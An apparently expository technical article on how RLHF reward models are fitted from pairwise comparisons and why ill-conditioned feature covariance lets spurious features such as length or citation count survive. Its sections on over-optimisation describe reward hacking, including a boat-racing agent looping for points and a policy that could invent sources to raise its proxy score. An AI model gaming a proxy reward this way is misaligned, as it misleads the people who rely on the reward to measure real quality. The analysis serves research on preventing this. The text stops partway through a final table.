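# Feature covariance, conditioning and the over-optimisation of learned rewards

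## How a reward is learned from comparisons and then optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for what makes its output good. People choose the output they prefer from each of many pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any output, and developers then train the original system to produce outputs that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. Developers use RLHF mostly on language models that have already learned to predict text.

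The score is an estimate of the true reward, r*, which is the score people would give an output on full reflection. The proxy reward is the learned or hand-written score that training optimises in place of r*. The two may agree closely on the outputs that people compared, but training changes the outputs in whatever way raises the proxy, and the two may disagree on the new outputs.

Human labellers are one of several sources of such a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same structure when the judge is another AI model or an automatic checker such as a unit test. A checker is written rather than fitted to data, so it has no fitting error. Developers usually fit a reward model to human choices. They can do the same with an AI judge's verdicts, or use its scores directly as the reward.

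### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the usual sequence. A developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers. That model writes two answers, y1 and y0, to the same prompt x, and a labeller picks one. The labeller never states a score, so something has to connect scores to choices. Most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for contests between players:

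P(people prefer y1 to y0) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the best policy either, so the absolute level of a reward is arbitrary.

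Maximum likelihood then picks the reward under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. This means minimising a loss, the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons. The loss for one comparison is about 0.1 if the reward gave the chosen answer a 90% chance of being chosen, and about 2.3 if it gave that answer a 10% chance. Gradient descent minimises the average loss by repeatedly changing the reward model's weights by a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest.

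The formula depends on assumptions about people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to it. Every answer has a fixed underlying value, each labeller adds a personal bias to each answer and picks the one with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around a single shared score. The procedure will still return a single score if half the labellers want brevity and the other half want detail, even though they share no such score.

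Comparisons are also very sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. An answer in a reward-model dataset typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer, and such scores would not help with a new answer, so the reward has to be a function of properties that many answers share.

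These properties are the features, φ, which are the numbers the reward model uses to score an output. They can be simple measurements such as length, or the activations in the last layer of a language model, the list of numbers it computes just before its output. In the linear case the reward is r = θᵀφ, the sum of the features after each is multiplied by a weight. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses this case, taking φ to be a language model without its last layer. It holds φ fixed to keep the mathematics tractable, whereas developers usually train the layers beneath as well. With φ fixed, as Sun and colleagues note, fitting the reward is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

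### Features, covariance and curvature

Two features are enough to show the geometry. Suppose the reward model receives only the number of relevant facts in an answer and the number of sources it cites. Each feature is rescaled so that its difference between the two answers in a comparison has a variance of 1. Suppose also that answers with more facts nearly always cite more sources, so the two differences have a correlation of 0.98. The feature covariance matrix, Σ, then has the variances of the two differences (both 1) on its diagonal and their covariance (0.98) in its off-diagonal entries.

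The comparisons form a thin ellipse tilted at 45 degrees when plotted as points with facts on one axis and sources on the other. Facts and sources increase together along the ellipse's long axis, while along its short axis facts increase as sources decrease. These two axes are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue. The long axis, with an eigenvalue of 1.98, is a strong direction, and the short axis, with an eigenvalue of 0.02, is a weak one. The condition number, κ, is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is 99 here. A matrix with a large κ is called ill-conditioned.

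The covariance matrix above is computed from the feature differences between the two answers in each labelled pair. If both answers come independently from one policy, it equals twice the feature covariance of that policy's answers to the same prompt. The covariance can be quite different for another policy, including the same model after optimisation.

Suppose the true reward depends on facts but not sources, so that θ* = (1, 0). Citing sources is then a spurious feature, correlated with quality in the data but contributing nothing to the true reward. The incorrect estimates (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5) are equally far from θ*. Across the labelled pairs, though, the typical error in the score difference is only 0.1 for (0.5, 0.5), enough to change a preference probability from 50% to 52.5%. For (1.5, 0.5) it is about 1, enough to change the probability from 50% to 73%. The comparisons therefore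 reveal the second error quickly but provide little evidence of the first, because facts and sources almost always vary together.

The curvature of the loss also reflects the strong and weak directions. With two weights, the loss near its minimum is shaped like a long valley, steep across the strong direction and almost level along the weak one. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures the curvature in each direction. For a squared-error loss on these differences, the Hessian is Σ up to a constant factor. The Bradley–Terry loss weights each comparison's contribution to the Hessian by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a choice. This weight is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so comparisons that the model predicts confidently add almost no curvature. The condition numbers of Σ and the Bradley–Terry Hessian are therefore related but not equal.

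Gradient descent starts from weights of zero and quickly descends the steep part of the loss to somewhere near (0.5, 0.5). The loss slopes only slightly from there to (1, 0), so each remaining step is short.

### Optimising a policy against the learned reward

A policy, π, is the language model regarded as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Stage two begins from the reference policy, π_ref, the model as it stood before optimisation against the reward, and looks for a policy that maximises

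average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers from the new policy, measured in nats. For example, a policy that draws 1,000 answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score has a divergence of about 5.9 nats, according to a formula used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and to stop the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones.

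The problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy keeps the reference policy's preferences and multiplies each by an exponential of the score. With β = 1, a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's relative odds by 2.7. With β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000.

The same exponential applies to errors in the reward. Suppose the reference policy would produce a particular worthless answer once in a million tries, and the reward model mistakenly gives it two points more than every other answer. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces that answer almost 500 times as often as all others combined. At β = 1, it produces it only about seven times in a million.

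Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text, so developers approximate the solution. The standard method has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples answers, scores each one with the penalty subtracted, and shifts the policy slightly towards those that scored well. Training therefore stops before the policy reaches the one given by the formula. Direct Preference Optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula to treat β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, and fits the policy to the comparisons in a single training stage with the Bradley–Terry loss. This removes the separate reward model, but the policy still implies a reward, which is learned from the same kind of comparisons.

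Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank answers correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best answer. Correct ranking is enough for sampling several answers and keeping the top one, but the penalised policy above also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which appear inside the exponential. Doubling every score, for example, has the same effect as halving β.

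### Over-optimisation

Optimising a proxy reward usually raises the true reward at first. Over-optimisation is the stage at which more optimisation still raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in true reward and relate it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Under the definition, over-optimisation requires the true reward to fall, so a gap between the proxy and the true reward is not enough. With the learned weights (0.5, 0.5) again and a true reward that counts only facts, a policy that adds one unit of facts and one of sources gains a point on both scores, and the error in the weights does no harm. If it adds three units of sources and no facts, the proxy rises by 1.5 and the true reward does not change, so the effort is wasted. If it adds three units of sources and drops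 one of facts, the proxy still rises by 1 but the true reward falls by 1, which makes this the only one of the three changes that is over-optimisation.

Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting. In *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, Lambert explains that an overfitted model improves on its training examples but gets worse on held-out examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy improves on the proxy even for held-out prompts, while the proxy becomes a worse measure of what users want. He calls this a problem of measurement rather than generalisation. That is right for the policy, but a reward model that misjudges answers unlike its training data has failed to generalise, and the policy's new answers are precisely where this happens. Lambert's list of causes, taken from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, allows for this failure. The reward model may be unable to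 represent people's preferences, it may have overfitted its training set, or the policy may be trained too hard against it.

A hand-written reward can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets, never finished the course, and scored on average 20% more than human players. Someone could read and rewrite the faulty rule in that case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. The faults of a learned model are harder to locate because they are in millions or billions of weights and depend on which answers people happened to compare.

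### Three questions to keep apart

For the linear reward, the loss is convex, so gradient descent can reach the minimum given enough time, and the condition number determines how long the weak directions take. This isn't guaranteed for reward models with many layers. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a fitted network attains the global minimum, and they include the resulting error as a separate term in their analysis.

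That minimum may differ from the intended reward for two reasons. The first is that a finite set of comparisons contains noise, and where the loss is nearly flat, a little noise moves the minimum a long way. More comparisons of the same kind slowly correct this error, but they do not correct the second, which comes from labellers who give credit for citations they never checked. If those labellers' choices follow the weights (0.7, 0.3), the minimum will be at those weights however many of them take part, and with better-conditioned data the fit would only reach the wrong weights sooner.

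Whether the remaining error matters once a policy is optimised depends on what the policy can do. With the weights (0.5, 0.5), the error does no harm if the policy can cite more sources only by reporting more facts, but it may do a great deal of harm if the policy can invent sources. Zhu and colleagues prove that a good fit does not guarantee a good policy, even when the true reward is linear and the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. They show that the error in the weights, measured by its effect on the labelled pairs, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Yet for any number of comparisons above one, there are cases in which a policy that takes the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, because the data barely represent some answers. Under the same assumptions about the data, a policy based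 on a reward that marks such answers down does approach the best policy as the number of comparisons grows.

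## Theory of the fit: what gradient descent learns first

A developer fits a reward model with a limited number of gradient steps, so more training might have removed some of the remaining errors. For a linear reward and a squared-error loss, the eigenvalues of Σ determine how large each error is after any number of steps. This loss applies when people give each answer a numerical score instead of choosing between two answers. Most of the theorems concern regression or classification in general, not reward models, and the comparison loss changes some of their conclusions.

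### A separate rate for each direction

Suppose the scores follow θ*ᵀφ exactly, without noise, and each feature has a mean of zero. With Σ taken over the scored answers, half the average squared error is

L(θ) = ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*).

Its gradient is Σ(θ − θ*), so a step of size η turns the error θ − θ* into (I − ηΣ)(θ − θ*). The matrix I − ηΣ has the same eigenvectors as Σ, which means that errors along different eigenvectors never mix. If λ_i is the eigenvalue of the i-th eigenvector and e_i is the error along it, then

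e_i after k steps = (1 − ηλ_i)^k × e_i at the start.

This error adds ½λ_i e_i² to the loss. When λ_i is small, the error shrinks slowly and adds little to the loss. A larger step size η speeds up the fit, but once η exceeds 2/λ_max, the error along the strongest direction grows at every step. With η = 1/λ_max, each step multiplies the error along the weakest direction by 1 − 1/κ, so removing most of that error takes a number of steps roughly proportional to κ.

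Suppose two features, quality and length, each have a variance of 1 over the scored answers and a correlation of 0.95. People care only about quality, so the true weights are (1, 0). The covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.95 for the direction in which quality and length rise together, and 0.05 for the direction in which quality rises as length falls, so its condition number κ is 39. Gradient descent, starting from zero weights with a step size of 1/1.95, proceeds as follows.

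| Steps | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Mean squared error, as a share of the target's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.9% |
| 60 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.1% |
| 151 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001% |

The first step removes all the error along the strong direction and 97.6% of the loss. The other 150 steps move weight from length to quality. A developer watching the loss would see little reason to continue after step 20, when the mean squared error is below 1% but length still has a weight of 0.30. That weight hardly affects predictions for answers like these, but it would matter if a policy could add length without quality.

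The condition number κ gives only the worst case. If people had cared about quality and length equally, with true weights of (0.5, 0.5), the fit would have finished in one step with the same features and κ. Gradient descent is slow to learn the part of θ* that lies along weak directions, and much of θ* lies there when a spurious feature closely tracks a real one.

### Curvature of the comparison loss

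The comparison loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where the margin m = θᵀδ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, and δ is the difference between their features. Differentiating once and then again gives

gradient = −(1 − σ(m)) δ

Hessian = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) δδᵀ

and the loss over a dataset averages both over its pairs. When all the weights are zero, every margin is zero and the Hessian is Σ/4, with Σ now taken over the feature differences in the labelled pairs. Training therefore begins much as it does with a squared-error loss. The factor in front of δδᵀ is the weight p(1 − p) again, which is about 0.0066 at a margin of 5. The factor in the gradient falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to about 0.0067 at a margin of 5. A pair that the model already ranks correctly and confidently has almost no further effect on the weights.

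*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicit hard-example mining, in which training concentrates on pairs with similar scores. Pairs that the model gets wrong have even more influence. At a margin of −5, the gradient factor is 0.993, about twice its value for a tie.

In the two-feature example, the confident pairs, those with large margins, mostly differ along the strong direction, so the curvature falls more in that direction than in the weak one. If the differences follow a normal distribution and the weights have reached (0.5, 0.5), the condition number of the Hessian is about 27, down from 39 at the start. The Hessian is then slightly better conditioned than Σ, but the curvature is lower in both directions.

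The comparison loss also makes the directions interact, whereas under squared error, progress along one eigenvector does not affect the others. A feature that is enough to rank a pair correctly raises the pair's margin, which removes most of the gradient the model could have used to learn a second feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In an example from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small network was trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

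*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) gives a condition for a spurious feature to be learned first. Suppose the spurious feature has strength β_s and agrees with the label in a share α of the training examples, while the real feature has strength β_c. In the paper's simplified model of a wide network, the spurious feature dominates early training if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. With 95% agreement it only has to be slightly stronger than the real feature, but with 75% agreement it has to be more than twice as strong. Fazla and Hashemi also trained an image classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. All of this work on starvation concerns classifiers. Reward models use the same logistic loss, so the mechanism carries over, but its strength depends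 on the features.

### The same effect in trained reward models

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examines the gradient in reward models themselves. A reward model usually computes its score from its internal representation of an answer's final token, as Lambert describes. For the linear layer that produces the score, the length of a pair's gradient is exactly (1 − σ(m)) times the distance between the two answers' representations. Two pairs that the model ranks equally badly can therefore change this layer by very different amounts. For example, a refusal and a harmful answer lie far apart, so they produce a larger gradient than a correct program and a copy with one faulty line, which lie close together.

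On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. They then divided each pair's loss by its distance relative to a running average, and trained models of two and three billion parameters on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points on reasoning pairs and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on average, though it fell slightly in some categories. In one setting, removing the running average cut average accuracy to 68%, compared with 72% for the ordinary loss.

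The gradient's dependence on distance isn't a mistake in the loss. When the features of two answers nearly coincide, only a large change in the weights can separate their scores, which is the weak-direction problem in a single pair. With fixed features, plentiful data and labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, reweighting pairs by distance would change how training reaches the minimum but not where the minimum is. Real comparisons don't meet these conditions, so reweighting may also shift the minimum to favour close pairs. The accuracy figures don't separate the effect of faster fitting from that of any change in the minimum.

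### Connectivity and separable data

The speed of a Bradley–Terry fit has a known bound in the simple case of rankings without features. Each item, such as a chess player, has its own score, and the comparisons form a graph with a link between any two items that have been compared. The vector δ for a comparison has entries +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other item. Summing δδᵀ over all comparisons gives the graph's Laplacian, a matrix whose second-smallest eigenvalue, a, measures how well connected the graph is.

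*Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2019) proves that each step of gradient descent removes at least a fraction 2c·a/d of the remaining gap between the loss and its minimum. Here d is the largest number of comparisons involving any one item, and c is the curvature factor at the largest margin the scores allow. Coming within ε of the minimum therefore takes at most on the order of (d/a) log(1/ε) steps. If every pair of items has been compared equally often, d/a is about 1. If 100 items form a chain, in which each has been compared only with its neighbours, d/a is about 2,000, because the two ends are linked only through all the items between them.

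Vojnovic and colleagues also found a case in which slow convergence is harmless. Adding a weak prior to the scores can make the fit orders of magnitude slower than using no prior. The comparisons contain no information about the overall level of the scores, so only the prior determines it, and a weak prior gives the loss almost no curvature in that direction. The level does not affect any predicted choice, and adjusting it directly at each step removes the delay.

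A finite minimum may not exist. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, give the known condition for ranking: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. A player who has won every match violates this condition, and raising that player's score always improves the fit. If each answer in a reward-model dataset had its own score, nearly every winning answer would violate it too, because answers rarely appear more than once.

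Shared features usually prevent this, but not if some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly. The data are then separable. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero without reaching it and the weights grow forever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved how this happens for logistic regression:

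θ(t) = θ̂ log t + a remainder that is bounded for almost all datasets.

The vector θ̂ points in the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible for weights of a given length. Pairs with large margins come to contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so only the pairs with the smallest margins determine the direction. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million would cut the loss about a thousandfold but only halve the error in direction. The result is specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, the optimiser developers use for most language models, leads to a different direction.

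If the training comparisons are separable, the size of a reward model's scores depends on how long it was trained. Longer training widens all the gaps between scores, which has the same effect on the policy as a smaller KL penalty. A linear layer on fixed features is unlikely to separate tens of thousands of noisy comparisons, but training all the layers of a network with billions of weights may well separate them.

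### Early stopping and ridge penalties

Stopping before convergence has much the same effect as penalising large weights. Ridge regression adds the penalty λ‖θ‖² to the average squared error. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared the two methods along each eigenvector. Where the eigenvalue is s, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the unpenalised weight, and gradient descent with very small steps keeps 1 − e^(−ts), where t is the number of steps multiplied by their size. Both keep nearly all of the weight where s is large and little where it is small, and they behave most alike when λ = 1/t.

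In the two-feature example, 20 steps correspond to a λ of about 0.1. Ridge regression with that penalty keeps 95% of the weight along the strong direction and 34% along the weak one, which gives weights of about (0.65, 0.31), compared with (0.70, 0.30) for gradient descent. Ali and colleagues prove that when t and λ are matched this way, the expected squared error in the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, whatever the features.

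The comparison has since become more favourable to early stopping. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods when the linear model is correct and the features are well behaved. It shows that the prediction error of early-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge regression, whereas even perfectly tuned ridge regression can do far worse than gradient descent as the dataset grows. The example suggests why, since a penalty strong enough to hold back the weak direction also shrinks the fit along the strong direction by 5%, while gradient descent fitted that direction completely in one step.

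Early stopping matters more for the logistic loss because the fully trained weights may be infinite. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study noisy labels and more features than examples, which guarantees separable data. If training stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. Training indefinitely prevents this, and the loss on new data goes to infinity even as the training loss goes to zero. The right stopping time depends on the unknown true weights, so a developer has to look for it with held-out data. They also show that the link between early stopping and ridge penalties holds approximately for every smooth convex loss, including the logistic loss. With matched settings, the weights from the two methods differ in direction by at most 45 degrees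 and in length by a factor of between 0.585 and 3.415. These bounds are loose enough that the methods could treat a particular spurious feature quite differently.

### How much a penalty adds to reliance on a spurious feature

If stopping early resembles a ridge penalty, results about ridge penalties also apply to a fit that is stopped early. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses linear regression on inputs with two parts: a core part x, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part y, which is correlated with x. In the paper's running example, x is a boat and y is the blue background behind it.

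They measure how much a model relies on the spurious part by replacing the core. The model receives the original background with an unrelated object, such as a truck, in front of it, and C is the covariance between its output and the original picture's label. Because the new object is unrelated to that label, any covariance must come from the background, and a model that ignores the background has C = 0. A large C also implies errors on pictures where the usual association fails. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on pictures whose objects and backgrounds are unrelated is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.4 when C is 0.6.

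With no penalty and enough data for a unique solution, the expected value of C is zero. The fitted weights are the true weights plus an error that comes only from noise in the labels. This error is as likely to favour a background as to count against it. The correlation between x and y, however strong, doesn't bias the fully converged fit.

A penalty λ > 0 removes this guarantee. When the number of examples is proportional to the number of features and both are large, C is close to a fixed quantity,

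C(λ) = θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ*,

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, P keeps only the spurious features, and τ is an effective penalty that grows with λ and allows for the limited data. In the two-feature example with unlimited data, τ equals λ and C is 0.95 times the weight on length. That weight is zero with no penalty, 0.08 at λ = 0.01, 0.31 at λ = 0.1 and about 0.36 at its peak near λ = 0.31. It then falls, to 0.08 at λ = 10, because a penalty that strong shrinks every weight.

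Bombari and Mondelli derive three upper limits on C that account for this shape. C can't exceed the strength of the correlation between the two parts, so uncorrelated backgrounds do no harm. It approaches zero as the penalty becomes very large. It also approaches zero as the penalty becomes very small, but how quickly depends on a matrix called the Schur complement,

S = Σ_yy − Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xy.

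For Gaussian data, S is the covariance left in the spurious features once the core features are known. For length and quality it is 1 − 0.95², so about a tenth of the variation in length is independent of quality. A fit can distinguish the two features only by this independent part, and when S is small, even a weak penalty allows substantial reliance on the spurious feature. The third limit also rises with the largest eigenvalue of Σ_yy. Bombari and Mondelli use this eigenvalue to describe how simple a spurious feature is, because a simple feature, such as a plain blue background, varies mostly along a few strong directions.

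They also analyse the penalty a developer would choose to minimise loss on new data of the same kind. With more examples than features, a small penalty lowers this loss. If the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the dataset is large enough relative to the number of features, the penalty with the lowest loss lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. The best predictor on such data gives length some weight, because length helps to predict quality as long as the two are correlated. Choosing a stopping time by held-out accuracy should have a similar effect, because early stopping closely follows ridge regression, but the proof covers only the penalty.

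A large network trained without a penalty may behave as if it had one. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network whose first layer is random and fixed and whose second layer has many more weights than there are examples. Its predictions match those of linear regression with a ridge penalty that stays positive even when the network's own penalty is zero. In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer network trained with almost no penalty also still relied on colour and background. This makes the zero-reliance result a weaker guide to reward models, which are also very large networks. All of these theorems assume a squared-error loss, and neither the theorems nor the experiments involve human comparisons.

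### Preconditioning and whitening

Gradient descent is slow along weak directions only because it uses the same step size in every direction. Preconditioning corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix. If that matrix is Σ⁻¹ and the step size is 1, the two-feature fit goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in one step. Whitening the features beforehand, so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances over the training data, has the same effect.

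Neither method moves the minimum of an unpenalised loss, so a reward fitted to labels that favour length will still favour length. The methods do change the result of stopping early or adding a penalty. A ridge penalty on the weights of whitened features shrinks the weights on quality and length by the same factor, so in the example the weight on length stays at zero for any λ. But a preconditioned fit also picks up noise in weak directions as fast as it picks up signal.

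Bombari and Mondelli tested partial whitening on photographs of boats and trucks, whitening only the backgrounds and keeping the ridge penalty the same. The more they whitened the backgrounds, the less the model relied on them. The ordinary test loss also got worse, because the background in these photographs helps to tell a boat from a truck.

In networks with several layers, features can develop at different speeds even when the inputs are whitened. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) restates a classic solution for a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs. If s measures how strongly a feature predicts the target, its learned strength u grows at a rate proportional to u(s − u). Growth is slow while u is small and faster when s is larger, so strong features appear first. Starting from u = 0.001, a feature with s = 1 is half learned at time 7, and one with s =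 0.1 at time 46.

Muon, an optimiser that some developers now use for large language models, removes most of this order. It keeps the directions in each weight matrix's gradient but gives them all equal strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested whether this helps against a spurious feature. They added a single pixel, whose position gave away the digit, to images of handwritten digits, and then measured accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, because it learned the shape of the digit first and relied on the pixel only later. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because stochastic gradient descent then learned the pixel first. Whether equalising the directions helps therefore depends on whether the spurious feature is the stronger one, and a developer who doesn't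 know which features are spurious can't tell in advance.

Batch size also matters. Jacobs and Burkholz show that noise from small batches partly restores the usual order under Muon. When the noise is large compared with the gradient, the average update is again roughly proportional to the gradient, so strong features grow faster than weak ones. In their experiments with vision and language models, smaller batches also produced simpler internal representations. Neither study involved training a reward model, but the results imply that two reward models with the same data and final loss could give length different weights because of the optimiser and batch size alone.

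## Theory of the data: which reward weights the comparisons pin down

For a linear reward, all optimisers reach the same weights once training has converged, provided the loss has a single lowest point. These fitted weights θ̂ still differ from the true weights θ* because of noise in the labellers' choices. Zhu and colleagues bound this error for labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and much of the later theory uses their bound.

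### Error on the labelled pairs

Let δ_i be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i, and let n be the number of comparisons. The bound uses the matrix

Σ_D = (1/n) × the sum of δ_i δ_iᵀ over all comparisons,

which is the feature covariance over the labelled pairs, without the mean subtracted. Zhu and colleagues measure the error in the weights as

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ = √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ_D (θ̂ − θ*)).

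This is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences over the labelled pairs. When Σ_D has no zero eigenvalues, then with probability at least 1 − α,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) √((d + log(1/α)) / n),

where d is the number of features and C is a fixed constant.

The proof has three steps. The loss has a curvature of at least γΣ_D in every direction. Its gradient at the true weights θ* is an average of n independent random terms with mean zero, so the gradient's size is of order √(d/n). Because θ̂ minimises the loss, the small gradient and the lower bound on curvature together limit how far θ̂ can be from θ*.

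The factor γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the limits on features and weights allow. If margins can reach 5, the bound is 38 times larger than if every pair were a tie, and offsetting this would take about 1,400 times as many comparisons. This is a worst case, because the proof treats every pair as if it had the largest possible margin.

An error that is small in this norm can still be large along a weak direction. The squared norm is the sum of λ_i e_i², where e_i is the error along the i-th eigenvector, so a norm of 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.1/√λ_i along that eigenvector. In the example with quality and length, where the eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05, the limits are about 0.07 along the strong direction and 0.45 along the weak one.

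Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that the error in the predicted score difference for a new pair of answers is at most the error on the labelled pairs multiplied by √(δᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ δ). The multiplier is about 1.0 if one answer has one more unit of both quality and length, 3.2 if the answers differ by one unit of length alone, and 6.3 if one answer is a unit longer and a unit worse.

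Nonlinear reward models have a similar limitation. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves a mostly classical bound for a finite set of N candidate models and n comparisons. The mean squared error in predicted preference probabilities is at most 4 ln(N/α)/n. With a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons and α = 0.05, the typical error is at most about 8 percentage points. But this average covers only pairs drawn in the same way as the labelled ones.

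### An example in which more data does not help

Zhu and colleagues prove that a greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring answer, can fail however much data there is. Their proof uses an example with one prompt and four possible answers. The answers differ in only two features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
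|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | n |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Labellers compare a1 with a2 in all but one of the comparisons. These two answers differ only in the second feature, so the estimate of its weight becomes more precise as n grows. The estimate of the first feature's weight depends on a single comparison of a2 with a3. Although a3 is better by one point, the labeller picks a2 with probability 27%. When that happens, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, and the greedy policy picks a1 or a2, both at least one point worse than a4. The expected loss therefore stays near 0.27 as n grows, well above the 0.1 in the theorem.

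In this proof, the policy fails by choosing one of the two most frequently compared answers and missing one that nobody compared, rather than by choosing a rarely compared answer that scored high by chance. Comparisons that include a4 aren't needed, because a4 differs from a3 exactly as a1 differs from a2. The problem is that the data vary little along the first feature. Σ_D has eigenvalue 1/n for that feature and (n − 1)/n for the second, so its condition number is n − 1, which grows with every comparison of a1 and a2.

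The example depends on this imbalance. If a fixed 1% of the comparisons were between a2 and a3, the greedy policy would find a4 given enough data. The theorem therefore applies to datasets that keep growing without adding variation in some direction, not to a fixed sampling process that runs longer.

### The pessimistic estimate

The alternative that Zhu and colleagues propose is to score each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. Let φ_π be the average features of the policy's answers, v the features of some reference point, and f the bound on ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ. The pessimistic policy maximises

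θ̂ᵀ(φ_π − v) − f × √((φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (φ_π − v)).

The subtracted term is small for a policy that moves along strong directions and large for one that moves along weak directions. Suppose that the fitted weights on quality and length are (0.7, 0.3), that the true weights are (1, 0), and that f is 0.1. With v set to the average features of the reference policy, three possible changes to that policy have these values:

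| Change | True gain | Proxy gain | Penalty | Pessimistic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more of quality and of length | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Two units more of length only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
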